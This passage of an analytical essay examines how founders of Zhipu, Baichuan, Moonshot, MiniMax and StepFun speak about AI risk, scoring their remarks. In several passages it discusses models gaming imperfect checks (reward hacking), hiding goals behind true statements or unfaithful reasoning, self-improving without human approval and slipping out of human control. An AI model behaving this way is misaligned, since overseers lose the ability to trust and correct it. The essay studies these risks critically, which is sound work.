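| March 2024 | Zhang, IDAIS-Beijing signature | Existential risk, five red lines | 4 |
| May 2024 | Tang, ICLR talk | Superalignment, in a heading | 3 |
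| June 2024 | Zhang, Beijing panel | Safety commitments | 1 |
| September 2024 | Tang, IDAIS-Venice signature | AI emergencies, checks on developers | At least 3 |
| September 2025 | Zhang, GLM-4.6 release | Limits of AI by 2030 | 0 |
| January 2026 | Tang, AGI-Next | Superintelligence, self-awareness | 0 |
| Probably 2026 | Zhang, Xueqiu interview | Jobs | 2 |
| May 2026 | Tang, essay on X | Jobs, need for regulation | 2 |

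Zhipu took its first formal steps towards a listing in April 2025. Every score of 3 or more predates this, as one would expect if the need to please investors made founders say less about danger. The company did not say less about its ambition. In July 2026, Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) still attributed Zhipu's strong share price to its focus on AI that rivals human intelligence.

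However, the occasions also changed. Two of the three high scores come from meetings devoted to AI safety, while the later remarks come from a product launch, a technology summit, an interview for investors and a social media post. The fairest comparison is between Tang's two technical talks, at ICLR in 2024 and at AGI-Next in 2026. The plans he showed at ICLR included a few words on a slide about superalignment, but the translated part of the AGI-Next talk does not mention it. That is a real but small decline. Tang's call for regulation, four months after the listing, also suggests that having public shareholders did not rule out discussing the subject.

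### University origins and international standing

Zhipu's ties to Tsinghua probably explain why its leaders signed the statements. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, helped start the dialogues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tang had been a vice-president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a partner in the Beijing meeting. Zhang and Tang's invitations therefore came from colleagues. The company also saw itself as more than a business. Turing Post quotes Zhang on an internal saying that money, however much the company raised or earned, would be "a hindrance on our road to AGI".

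But a Tsinghua background did not guarantee that a founder would sign or discuss risk. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied there as an undergraduate under Tang's supervision, according to AI Frontline, but FAR.AI's list of signatories includes nobody from Moonshot. Tang's own 2023 slides came from the same academic setting and hardly discuss risk.

A wish for international standing explains other parts of the record. In 2023 Tang said one aim of his plan was to leave a Chinese voice on the road to AGI. In its description of itself for the World Internet Conference (2025), the ChatGLM team emphasised foreign recognition, including invitations to ICLR and the Web Conference, an article in *Nature*, and being the only Chinese organisation among the 15 most-liked on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform. The statements also put Zhang's and Tang's names beside those of Geoffrey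 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous researchers.

The ICLR slides fit this explanation especially well. In them, Tang matched Zhipu's products with OpenAI's, pairing ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with DALL·E, and CodeGeeX with Codex, among others. Because Zhipu measured itself against OpenAI, which had a superalignment team, it had reason to list superalignment as future work whether or not anyone at Zhipu was ready to start on it.

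Concern for its reputation explains Zhipu's later silence on safety less well. In June 2025 OpenAI described Zhipu as an extension of Beijing's efforts to push Chinese AI abroad. A company worried about its reputation overseas would have had good reason to stress safety after that. But in September Zhang told reporters that Zhipu was "flattered" by the attention and that its expansion was "normal business".

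Tsinghua therefore better explains the signatures, and the rivalry with OpenAI better explains the slide. Neither explanation rules out real concern. Stronger evidence of concern would be Zhang or Tang raising loss of control, unprompted and in his own words, to Chinese customers or investors. Zhang had a good opportunity in the Xueqiu interview, when he said that nobody can fully take a model apart and explain why it works. But he was explaining how engineers came to accept black-box methods, and he did not present this lack of understanding as a reason to worry.

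## Baichuan: Wang Xiaochuan on extinction, successors and symbiosis

On the Beijing panel in June 2024, Wang Xiaochuan compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction with that of nuclear bombs. In February 2026 he told a Chinese state television audience that AI was like a child, and that a parent would not fear a child for being more intelligent. He also said he would accept AI as a species. Between the two remarks, his company largely stopped competing to build AGI and turned to medicine.

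### Mathematics, language and life

Wang won a gold medal at the 1996 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and ran the search company Sogou from 2010 to 2021. Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026) quotes him summarizing progress as turning first physics, then language and then life into mathematics. According to Turing Post, he has called the language step the biggest advance since Newton. Newton's equations let people calculate where a planet will be, and a language model turns words into numbers and calculates which word is likely to come next. Wang hopes that a mathematical model of living things will follow, so he sees medicine as the next stage of the same project and not only as a market for chatbots.

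In August 2023, four months after Baichuan began work, Wang told the media that China's AI race still had room for companies other than the big corporations, as Li Jingya reported in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*. His comment scores 0 on the remark scale, though a product launch is an unlikely place to discuss extinction.

### "Making people"

Three months after the panel, Wang gave a long interview to 腾讯新闻《潜望》, a series from the news service of Tencent, one of Baichuan's investors. The interview was about o1, a new OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The interviewer first asked what Wang knew about OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

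Wang brought up safety himself when he discussed the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. He reasoned that the board members were neither stupid nor bad, so they must have seen something that outsiders had not. He thought people inside the company had objected that Altman put technical breakthroughs ahead of safety. He had also heard that an OpenAI researcher was telling friends about a breakthrough. Together, these led him to conclude in late 2023 that OpenAI had made progress in reinforcement learning.

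Wang treated a dispute about safety as a clue to a competitor's technology. He didn't say what harm the board might have feared, or whether Baichuan could face the same choice between speed and safety. The remark scores 1 under the rule for unclear mentions of 安全, although he was plainly not talking about content rules.

Later in the interview he said that developers of large models are "making people" (造人), by which he meant digital employees. In his view, a model is a different kind of thing from a calculator or a car because it can use language, think and communicate, and because it learns from the knowledge and experience humans have left behind. Baichuan most wanted to make a doctor.

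Wang talked about shortages rather than the obvious possibility that an artificial employee could replace a human one. He argued that when supply falls short of an existing need, a company that creates the supply has a market. When Baichuan signed an agreement with Beijing Children's Hospital in August 2024, he predicted an AI paediatrician with a senior doctor's expertise within three years. He compared this to creating a million such doctors, enough for township clinics across the country. The argument is persuasive for a clinic that cannot find a paediatrician, but less so for a city hospital that employs several, since the same software would work there too.

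Wang also described a possible route to AGI. Models would learn to solve problems by writing code, and running that code could produce a new neural network, which might then merge with the original model. He said AGI would be near once this worked. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 would allow this kind of self-improvement only with human approval and assistance. Wang did not mention any danger in this, although he had spoken of human extinction in June.

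### Symbiosis and merging

Turing Post's profile of Baichuan, written in late November 2024, presents Wang as an optimist. He expected a "symbiotic era" in which AI would become a collaborator rather than a tool, and people and machines would form a civilisation with shared intelligence. In December 2025 he forecast that AGI would arrive by 2030 and that people and machines would then merge.

These are different futures. In symbiosis, people and AI remain distinct, and the arrangement is stable for as long as each needs the other. AI systems currently need people to make their chips, run their power stations and correct their mistakes. If machines take over that work, AI will no longer need people, who will still depend on it. Anyone hopeful about symbiosis has to explain why the machines would keep cooperating after that.

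Merging seems to avoid this difficulty, because no separate machine would exist that could do without people. But a merged person might lose control without noticing if the machine part made most of the decisions. People who refused to merge would also have to live alongside far more capable people. The symbiotic era and the forecast, as a bare prediction, both score 0 because neither includes a stated harm.

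Wang predicted that AGI would arrive soon, but two months later he was telling the public not to be afraid. This fits poorly with the idea that founders who expect AGI soonest will sound the most worried. Three months before Wang's forecast, Zhang Peng of Zhipu had doubted that full superintelligence would exist by 2030. AGI is a lower bar, so the two men did not necessarily disagree.

### The child analogy

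The television remarks come from *Zhongguancun Dialogue · AI New Year's Eve*, a 4 February 2026 programme from Yangshipin, the video platform of the state broadcaster China Media Group. In another conversation on the programme, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI and a governance scholar discussed how companies could use AI agents and what young people should learn about AI, according to *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026). Speakers tend to be reassuring on a festive programme for the general public, and they can mention extinction more easily at a conference of AI researchers.

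Wang's comparison can be set out as an argument:

1. Parents do not fear a child merely because it becomes more intelligent than they are.
2. People are to AI as parents are to a child.
3. People therefore need not fear AI merely because it becomes more intelligent than they are.

The first premise is true of most parents, and it makes a fair point against some warnings about AI, since a more capable being need not want to harm a less capable one. The problem is the second premise. People make AI, as parents make children, but they also make bombs. The conclusion follows only if AI also shares whatever quality in children keeps their parents from fearing them.

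Most children also become attached to the people who raise them and feel some sympathy for others, because evolution has given humans those tendencies. An AI system has whatever tendencies its training produces. Models do inherit something human by learning from human writing, as Wang's remark about "making people" suggests, and that may help. But human writing includes the thoughts of tyrants and swindlers, and a model has to predict those too. Alignment is the problem of getting a model to act on the right part of what it has learned, since it can learn a great deal about kindness without acting kindly. The analogy therefore assumes a solution to the problem that worries people.

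Parents also trust their children because they have brought them up. Wang had used a child to explain AI training in the Tencent interview. He said a teacher can show a child each step, or can say only whether the result is right and leave the child to find a method. Reinforcement learning is the second kind of teaching. Wang considered it powerful because checking an answer is easier than finding one, just as it is easier to see whether a route through a maze hits a wall than to find the way out.

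This works well for mazes and mathematical proofs, and Wang argued that it would work for medicine, where many questions have standard answers. Nobody has an equally simple check for whether a model cares about people. A model trained on an imperfect check may learn to pass it without caring about people, just as a child whose parents praise a tidy room but look only at the floor may learn to push everything under the bed. This would be harder to detect in a more capable model.

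Training can also produce behavior that nobody asked for. Baichuan once used reinforcement learning to teach a model classical Chinese poetry, with a program that checked the number of characters, the pattern of tones and the rhymes. Wang said the model also began to write matching couplets, which nobody had taught it to do. Earlier in the interview, however, he had listed such couplets among the things the program checked, which somewhat weakens the example. An unintended goal would be much harder to spot than a couplet, especially in a model that had learned what its trainers wanted to see.

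A child and an advanced AI system also differ in power. A child is weaker than its parents for many years, so its early mistakes do limited damage and its parents have time to correct them. As an adult, it lives among others with similar abilities, under laws that they can enforce. An advanced AI system might become more powerful than its makers much faster, and could run as thousands of copies. Parents might be delighted by a brilliant daughter but feel differently if she could also overrule every court and defeat every army.

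Finally, parents usually expect their children to outlive them and take their place, which makes Wang's statement that he would accept AI as a species ambiguous. He may have meant that AI could be a new kind of being that lives alongside humans, which would fit the symbiotic era, or that AI could succeed humans as children succeed their parents. On the second reading, people might mind being replaced less because of the analogy, but they would be no safer. Even as consolation the analogy is weak, since parents who die normally leave other humans behind. Wang can also accept such an end only on his own behalf.

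If Wang was dismissing the fear of AI, the remark scores 0 and is recorded as a dismissal. If he was accepting that AI might replace humanity, it scores 4, however calmly he said it, because he was treating human extinction as possible. His other remarks about symbiosis and merging make the first reading more likely.

Wang is not the only person in Chinese AI to use the comparison. At the June 2026 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the 2024 panel, a backdrop referred to "100 kinds of relationship between humans and AI". The academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, said they are parents and children, as 任 (2026) reported in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系*. Huang had also taken part in the March 2024 meeting that produced the red lines, so a person can evidently use the comparison and still think AI needs firm limits.

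### Did Wang change his mind?

The nuclear comparison and the child analogy are compatible. The first is about how much damage AGI could do, and the second is about whether people should fear it for being more intelligent. Someone could consistently believe that AGI has the power to destroy humanity but probably won't want to. Wang may also have feared in 2024 that people would use AGI as a weapon, in which case he could still trust AGI itself in 2026.

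Taken together, however, the two remarks are not very reassuring. Parents can trust an ordinary child because a mistake would rarely kill anyone. If the child had access to nuclear weapons, even very good parents would want more than general confidence in their upbringing. Anyone who holds both views therefore has reason to ask for strong evidence that AGI would be well disposed towards people, and for a way to stop it if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

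Wang's optimism was not new in 2026. The interview about "making people" came three months after the panel, and the profile describing the symbiotic era came about two months after that. He may have become less worried, but more likely he held both views throughout and stressed whichever suited the occasion. His company's position may have encouraged the calmer one. In January 2026 he said that Baichuan had about 3 billion yuan in cash and might consider a stock market listing in 2027. By then it was also selling medical AI, and describing AI as a dangerous species would probably put patients off.

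### Medicine, AGI and the investors of 2023

In November 2025, seven months after Baichuan changed strategy, Wang said that investors in 2023 had preferred AGI to his own interest in medicine. He had said something similar well before the change. In September 2024 he told Tencent's interviewer that the company "did not dare" to talk loudly about medicine in 2023, because people doubted that it was feasible and asked about the business model and ethics. The earlier interview makes it less likely that he revised his account to fit the new strategy, as founders often do.

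His earlier career supports what he says. After leaving Sogou in 2021 he went into medicine and the life sciences, and in 2022 he and his former Sogou colleague Ru Liyun founded a health company, Wuji Zhikang. He founded Baichuan only after ChatGPT appeared. Still, the AGI label was good for raising money. According to TMTPost's *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* (2026), a critical column that relies partly on unnamed former employees, Baichuan raised 50 million dollars in its first round, 300 million more by October 2023, and 5 billion yuan in July 2024, at a valuation of about 20 billion yuan.

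That last round closed the month after Wang compared AGI with nuclear bombs. Investors had probably agreed on most of the terms by June, but his remark evidently did not lead them to withdraw.

Investors' attitudes to the AGI label changed quickly. Before ChatGPT, investors had called Yan Junjie of MiniMax a fraud for talking about AGI. In 2023 they wanted a Chinese OpenAI. By March 2024 the venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu was saying publicly that he would not invest in any Chinese company developing large models. These shifts give founders good reason to change how they describe their plans, so the label is a poor measure of what they want.

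Wang's turn to medicine is better evidence, because he gave something up for it. Baichuan announced a stronger focus on healthcare in August 2024, and in April 2025 Wang told staff that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medical AI. TMTPost reports that nearly all the co-founders objected and that he overruled them. One person told TMTPost that Baichuan could have become the first Chinese developer of large models to go public. The co-founders have since left, and Ru was the last to go. Turing Post cautions that Baichuan has not explained every departure, so some of them may have left for reasons other than the disagreement over medicine.

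A less flattering explanation is that Wang turned to medicine partly because he expected to lose the race to build general models. Training them was becoming very expensive, and larger companies could afford to keep going for longer. Some former employees called him conservative, and insiders thought that a few not very successful ventures after Sogou had left him unwilling to stake everything on general models. Both explanations could be true, since an old interest in medicine would have made the switch easier.

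In September 2024 Wang predicted that writing code would become the next core ability of large models and would bring AGI close. Ru, a senior colleague, wanted Baichuan to invest heavily in coding, according to TMTPost. Wang chose medicine instead, so building AGI first was evidently not his overriding goal by then.

Wang may still have believed that someone would build AGI. He forecast AGI by 2030 after Baichuan had stopped training new giant general-purpose models, when he had much less to gain from the prediction. The label "AGI start-up" conflates believing that AGI is near with wanting to build it, and the belief may well have more influence on a founder's willingness to talk about catastrophe. Wang gave the gravest warning on the 2024 panel, although Baichuan proved the least committed to the AGI race of the three companies on stage with that ambition.

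### Leaving the race

In May 2026, when Baichuan released a new medical model, Wang told the media why he had chosen medicine over general models. He said he could have carried on with general models, but even a glorious stock market listing would not have made him less anxious. Zhipu and MiniMax had both listed by then, and the TMTPost column suggested he might be consoling himself. Wang also admitted that his biggest mistake was pursuing too many lines at once, including general models and medicine.

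He described the anxiety of running a company in a crowded market. He did not say in these remarks that he had left because AGI was dangerous, so they score 0, and Baichuan's withdrawal is not evidence of caution about AGI. In another interview that year, he praised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent voice on AI risk, for his deep understanding of technology, citing the success of Anthropic's models at writing code.

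## Moonshot AI: Yang Zhilin on self-improving AI and alignment

Unlike Baichuan, Moonshot stayed in the AGI race. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said on a podcast in 2024 that his team were people "who believe AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next decade", according to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. That year he also said that AI should learn to improve itself without human data, and that he expected this within two or three years. He said very little about how people would keep such a system under control.

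### How often safety came up

Transcripts are available for three conversations Yang had in 2024. Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese outlet that covers technology companies, published a long interview with him on 21 February. Tencent News published an even longer one on 29 February, conducted while Moonshot was raising more than a billion dollars in a round led by Alibaba. In November, Yang answered reporters' questions about k0-math, a new model for mathematical reasoning.

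| Conversation | Questions | Answers on self-improvement, alignment or interpretability | Answers on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas Unicorn, February 2024 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Tencent News, February 2024 | About 110 | 3 | 3 |
| Reporters, November 2024 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Self-improvement here includes training a model on data it has generated. The two right-hand columns together make up about 8 per cent of the answers, and safety alone makes up 2 per cent. Tencent's interviewer raised safety all three times, among the last fifteen or so questions.

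One of the three was about Geoffrey Hinton's repeated calls for AI safety. Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would advance. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan later read the dispute on OpenAI's board similarly, as a clue to technical progress. Yang's inference was reasonable, since few people fear a technology they expect to fail. But Yang shared Hinton's confidence, and two questions later he put the chance that scaling (making models better by adding data and computing power) would ultimately fail at about zero. He did not say why he was less worried than Hinton.

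The interviewer also asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he came to run a dominant AI company. He thought the question premature, but said Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and to add more safety measures to its models. Asked what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing, he named nothing and said he was optimistic that AGI would help civilisation reach its next stage. The interview scores 1 on the remark scale, for his mention of unspecified safety measures. On the Beijing panel in June, he went further and raised the possibility of a model having its own intentions.

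Interviewers choose the questions, so the low count partly reflects what they thought their readers wanted. Yang was also aware of investors as an audience. When Overseas Unicorn asked whether AI companies should talk about AGI or about a hugely popular app, he answered that the story a company tells depends on its investors' mindset. He added that Moonshot regarded both AGI and its product as goals in their own right.

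### The power cord and the data cord

Yang described today's AI to Overseas Unicorn as a black box that produces intelligence from two inputs, a power cable and a data cable. Because the supply of data is limited, he said, the next generation must "unplug the data cable" and keep producing intelligence for as long as the electricity flows (translation from ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*).

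This is a description of AI that learns from its own output, although the picture alone doesn't make that obvious. The steps are as follows:

1. A language model learns by adjusting itself to examples, and most of those examples come from things people have written.
2. Developers will run short of good text. Yang expected this to happen in 2024, and thought that images and video could put the problem off for a year or two.
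3. Electricity contains no lessons. It pays for computation, and one thing developers can do with computation is run an existing model and have it write.
4. With no data from outside, the new examples must therefore be the model's own writing. Developers keep the good examples and train the model on them.
5. The improved model writes better examples, so developers can repeat the process.

Yang confirmed the fourth step elsewhere in the interview. He thought that in 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation might involve data the model itself had generated. By 2026 a developer might use ten times as much computation to run models as to train them, so about 91 per cent of the total would go into generating examples rather than serving users. He summed this up as "inference becomes training" (inference means running a model).

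The fifth step is the doubtful one, because a model that trained on everything it wrote would also learn its own mistakes. Something has to separate good examples from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can check many of the answers. Yang acknowledged that data was relatively easy to generate in those fields, but that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. In November 2024 he described a halfway stage in which people label perhaps 100 examples and the AI does the rest of the thinking. This would greatly reduce the need for human data but not eliminate it.

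Self-improving AI appealed to Yang because it could surpass people instead of only learning from them. He told Overseas Unicorn that models beyond the level of a future GPT-6 could improve themselves entirely, and that this was how AI would surpass existing human ability. He was answering a question about how many more researchers Moonshot needed, and his main point was that AGI does not take many people. He told Tencent that continuous improvement without human data was one of two major milestones ahead, the other being a single model that handles every kind of input. He expected both in two to three years, possibly sooner, and "some degree of AGI" within three.

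Human data gives a model knowledge, but people also use examples and ratings to show the model what they want from it. As the human share of the data shrinks, so does this influence, unless developers find another way to exert it. A flaw in one model's aims could pass into the examples it writes, and then into the successor trained on them. Each more capable successor would also make superalignment harder.

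Yang did not discuss any of this. He talked about overcoming the data shortage and about saving energy, since developers can spread the work of generating examples over many sites instead of using one enormous cluster. That would also make the process harder to monitor and switch off. He did not say who would test each new model, what result would make Moonshot stop, or whether people would always be able to shut the system down. Nor did he make human approval and assistance a condition of self-improvement. Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, the scientists who met in Beijing put self-improvement without human approval and assistance on their list of red lines.

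Reinforcement learning already trains models on their own attempts at a task, and companies routinely use it to improve mathematics and coding, so it would be unfair to treat Yang's picture of self-improving AI as a plan for runaway superintelligence. His version differs in its end point, a system that no longer needs any human data, which is where a plan for control matters most.

Yang was still linking AI to energy two years later. *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (Li, 2026) reports that in his keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026, he said building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence. He presented this as a contest in efficiency. Moonshot was trying to get more from limited data, handle long tasks at lower cost, and have groups of AI agents work together.

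### Alignment as a data problem

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang treated alignment as an expensive stage of production that better technology would make cheap. He distinguished between pre-training data, from which a model learns to predict text, and alignment data, which costs more because people have to write good answers or compare the model's answers. He thought a company that could generate alignment data artificially might cut the cost of alignment by several orders of magnitude.

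He also said that alignment has a scaling law, meaning that errors fall predictably as developers add resources. In ChinaTalk's English version, he says this means alignment "can be solved as long as the right data can be found". His claim in Chinese was probably narrower. Yang had just been talking about hallucination, in which models state falsehoods, and the "it" in 它肯定是可以被解决的 ("it can definitely be solved") more naturally refers to that. On this reading, he predicted that alignment training would solve hallucination, and did not claim that data would solve alignment as a whole. But he went on to say that AI is essentially a bunch of scaling laws, which implies that there are few, if any, problems that scaling cannot solve.

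More data of the same kind may not help with alignment in the wider sense, which concerns a system's goals. Suppose 70 per cent of human raters approve of a plan that looks good but has a hidden flaw. With 100 ratings, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 ratings, it falls to about 0.46 percentage points. The extra ratings give the developer a more precise estimate of approval but don't reveal the flaw. A model trained on those ratings learns to produce plans that people approve of, even if they are flawed.

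Generating the ratings with a model makes them cheaper, but the model may have the same blind spot as the people it learned from, as well as others of its own.

Yang's approach still has some merit. Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through data, and "the right data" could include examples of a model not cheating when it has an incentive to. But to collect such examples, someone has to be able to recognise good behaviour.

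He also told the interviewers that ultimately everything is instruction-following, and that instructions would grow from ten words to perhaps a million. He used the idea to explain how Moonshot would tailor Kimi to each user. A model that followed such long instructions faithfully would be very useful, but it would also obey a user who wanted to do harm unless it had limits that users could not override. Yang did not mention such limits in the interview.

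### Interpretability and trust

Overseas Unicorn's interviewers brought up Anthropic's emphasis on interpretability and pointed out that Yang had just called models a black box. He answered that interpretability is fundamentally about trust. He said that if a model never or hardly ever hallucinated, nobody would need an explanation, because everything it said would be correct. He added that explanation might be part of alignment, giving the example of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

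This is sensible for a product that answers questions. People trust a calculator without knowing how it works because it has always been right. But a calculator's answers are easy to check, and it takes no actions of its own. An AI agent could state only true facts while working towards a goal its owner would reject. Interpretability research might reveal such a goal, but the agent's written reasoning would reveal it only if that reasoning were accurate. The self-explanations that Tang Jie wanted from models have the same limitation.

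Later in the interview, Yang discussed trust again, this time in a commercial context, saying that the long-term value of an AI product would depend on how much personal information users were willing to give it. He said the product had to be engaging and human-like to gain their trust, so that they would come to see it as a friend they could tell anything. People can trust a system in this way whether or not it deserves it, and an untrustworthy system that they regarded as a friend would be more dangerous than one they kept at a distance.

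### Power in a few hands

The harm Yang described most clearly in 2024 was political. AI Proem paraphrases him as saying on the podcast that he hoped AGI would free people from working for money and let anyone direct a film or compose music, but that if it went wrong, only a few people would control AI and the risks would grow. AI Proem adds that he therefore saw open source as a way to spread the technology, and believed that open, personalised models could prevent a dystopia. This scores 2, for social harm.

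The part of AI Proem's account about open source calls for some caution. In February 2024 Yang told Tencent that open models lagged behind closed ones, and that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to release it openly. AI Proem published its account after Moonshot openly released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the company's new policy may have influenced the paraphrase. Yang may also have changed his mind during 2024.

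Open release makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI, but it does not help with loss of control. It may make that risk worse, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of them will remove its safeguards. This became more pressing as Moonshot caught up. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 appeared to be closing in on the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and had topped one ranking for coding.

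### The Kimi K2 interview

After the release of K2, Yang gave another long interview, which The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarises in ten points. The summary appeared in July 2026, around the time of K3, but the interview almost certainly dates from 2025, because it is about K2 and refers to his snow-mountain interview of February 2024 as a year old. The English quotations look machine-translated ("Cloud" for Claude, "scaling load" for scaling law), so their exact wording deserves little weight.

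In this interview Yang called AGI a direction rather than a step anyone reaches overnight. He said models already beat 99 per cent of people in some mathematics and programming contests, while their other abilities lag. He compared AI to the steam engine, which arrived quickly but took a century to reorganise the economy. He had earlier likened his work to driving towards snow-covered mountains without knowing what was in them, and he now hoped the mountain had no end.

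If AGI arrives gradually, people have more time to notice and correct problems, which is a reason for calm. But a company that recognises no finish line has no obvious point at which to stop and ask whether it is safe to continue. It would have to choose those points itself, for example a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The AI Corner's summary includes no such test.

Yang was reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, and took from it the idea that problems are inevitable and can be solved. This is attractive as a view of science, but people usually solve problems by trial and error, and they could not try again after an accident that permanently removed human control.

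Yang came closest to discussing the hard part of alignment when he talked about managing staff. He compared giving staff detailed orders to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, and setting them targets to reinforcement learning. He said people could "hack" targets by meeting the measure while missing its purpose, and admitted that he had not found the right balance. AI researchers call the same behaviour in models reward hacking. Yang understood the problem, but an employee who games a bonus scheme does limited damage and is eventually caught, which might not be true of an advanced AI.

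ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin’s Vision*, a software vendor's blog post, also credits him with the idea that AI could conduct alignment research. The post gives no quotation, so this is weak evidence. According to the post, the benefit would be better generalisation, meaning that what a model learns on one task carries over to others. This again treats alignment as a way to make models more capable. OpenAI's superalignment team had also planned to hand alignment research to AI, but its aim was to control systems smarter than people. It is unclear how far the AI doing that research could be trusted, and Moonshot's version has the same problem if the models it trains are powerful enough.

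Near the end of the K2 interview, the interviewer asked whether AI would destroy human civilisation. Yang replied, "I don't think so," but added that nobody could say there was no risk and that "we can do a lot of things". Read literally, his answer scores 4, because he declined to rule that outcome out. It is a much weaker 4 than Wang Xiaochuan's comparison with nuclear bombs, because Yang was answering a direct question and thought the outcome unlikely. "Survivable risk" is The AI Corner's own phrase for his position.

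The summary reports that Yang saw AI as a magnifier of human civilisation that would speed up learning and scientific discovery, but it doesn't list the things that people could do. He divided the meaning of human life into creation, experience and love, and expected AI to take over most creative work but leave the other two alone. If AI magnifies civilisation, however, it would also magnify wars and fraud. The comparison also leaves out the possibility, which Yang had suggested in June 2024, that a model might have its own aims.

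### Why build AGI at all?

Yang gave his most direct answer in January 2026, in a talk at the AGI-Next summit that was mostly about technical matters such as Kimi's training and architecture. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he quoted a conversation with Kimi about why people should continue to develop AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

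Yang was giving a prepared talk to a Chinese audience, so he apparently chose to bring up the fear of AGI. Founders had rarely done that, and it shows that he thought the fear needed an answer. The summary mentions no particular harm, so the remark scores 0, but his dismissal of the fear is recorded.

The argument gains no authority from having come from Kimi, because Moonshot trained the model and a chatbot will readily generate reasons to continue when asked for them. But Yang chose to repeat the argument, so it is fair to judge it as his.

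The argument is strongest against people who want to abandon AGI forever. If AGI could cure diseases and expand knowledge far beyond what people can manage alone, never building it would be an enormous loss. But the argument does not address the many people who fear AGI and want developers to wait until they know how to control it. Human extinction would also mean permanently giving up the upper bound of civilisation.

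Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build AGI now, *q* the lower chance if they wait, and *c* the share of AGI's total value lost to the delay. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, waiting is better whenever *c* is less than (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). With invented values of 10 per cent for *p* and 5 per cent for *q*, the threshold is about 5.3 per cent. The higher Yang sets the upper bound of civilisation, and the longer he expects people to enjoy it, the smaller the share lost to a delay of several years. His premise therefore gives him a reason to wait, provided that waiting does reduce the danger.

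That proviso is open to dispute. If Moonshot paused alone, other companies would carry on, and the danger might hardly change. A delay would also harm people who are ill now. A founder could reasonably argue that it is better for a careful company to reach AGI before a careless one, but this argument would be odd coming from Yang, because he told reporters in November 2024 that AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it.

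## MiniMax and StepFun: Yan Junjie and Jiang Daxin on AGI as a benefit

Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Jiang Daxin of StepFun, whose companies are both in Shanghai, talk about AGI mainly as something to build and share. They have said very little about its dangers in Chinese or English. Neither man clearly mentioned loss of control or human extinction on any of the seven occasions below.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Main subject | Score |
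|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Yan, conference round table | Error rates and prices | 0 |
| May 2025 | Jiang, press interview | The technical path to AGI | 0 |
| July 2025 | Yan, "Everyone's AI" keynote | Access and monopoly | 0 |
| September 2025 | Jiang, investment forum | The future of AI agents | 0 |
| December 2025 | Yan, conversation with Luo Yonghao | Unease about successful models | 0, provisional |
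| July 2026 | Yan, letter to staff | Commitment to AGI | 0 |
| November 2026 | Yan, English-language podcast | Costs and open source | 0 |

MiniMax published the keynote in full. Most of the other scores are based on press accounts, and a reporter may have left out a remark that would change a score.

### From error rates to "Everyone's AI"

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yan was worried that AI made too many mistakes, as Sun (2024) reports in *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax*. Yan put the error rates of Chinese models at 60 to 70 per cent, against 30 to 40 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. He hoped to reach single digits within a year, and listed better alignment, more efficient training and new network structures as ways to do so.

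A developer whose models fail most of the time has little immediate reason to fear that they will escape. But an error rate measures how often a model fails at a task, and a model with a harmful goal would be more dangerous if it failed less often.

Yan gave his keynote at the same conference a year later, on 26 July 2025. The transcript from MiniMax (2025) presents AI as a way to amplify human skills. A good animated video of Labubu, a popular toy, had once taken up to two months to make, and Yan said MiniMax's video model could produce one within a day. He then asked whether anyone would monopolise a technology that was improving so fast, and gave three reasons for thinking not:

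- Companies train their models for different purposes, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so a variety of models will coexist.
- Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one model to dominate.
- Open-source models are catching up quickly, although the best performance may still come from closed ones.

Yan said he believed AGI would become a reality and that it "must serve the many, not the few". This scores 0 because he mentioned monopoly only to say that it would not happen. By saying "must", he came close to admitting that it could, and such an admission would score 2.

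Yan's theme fit the official message at the conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang said there that AI should be an international public good, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and unequal access as major challenges. The theme also suited MiniMax, since a smaller company benefits if customers and investors believe that no American rival will take the whole market. Yan may still have been sincere. But Li also said that humanity should always control AI, and Yan did not mention that point.

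### Two warnings at the same conference

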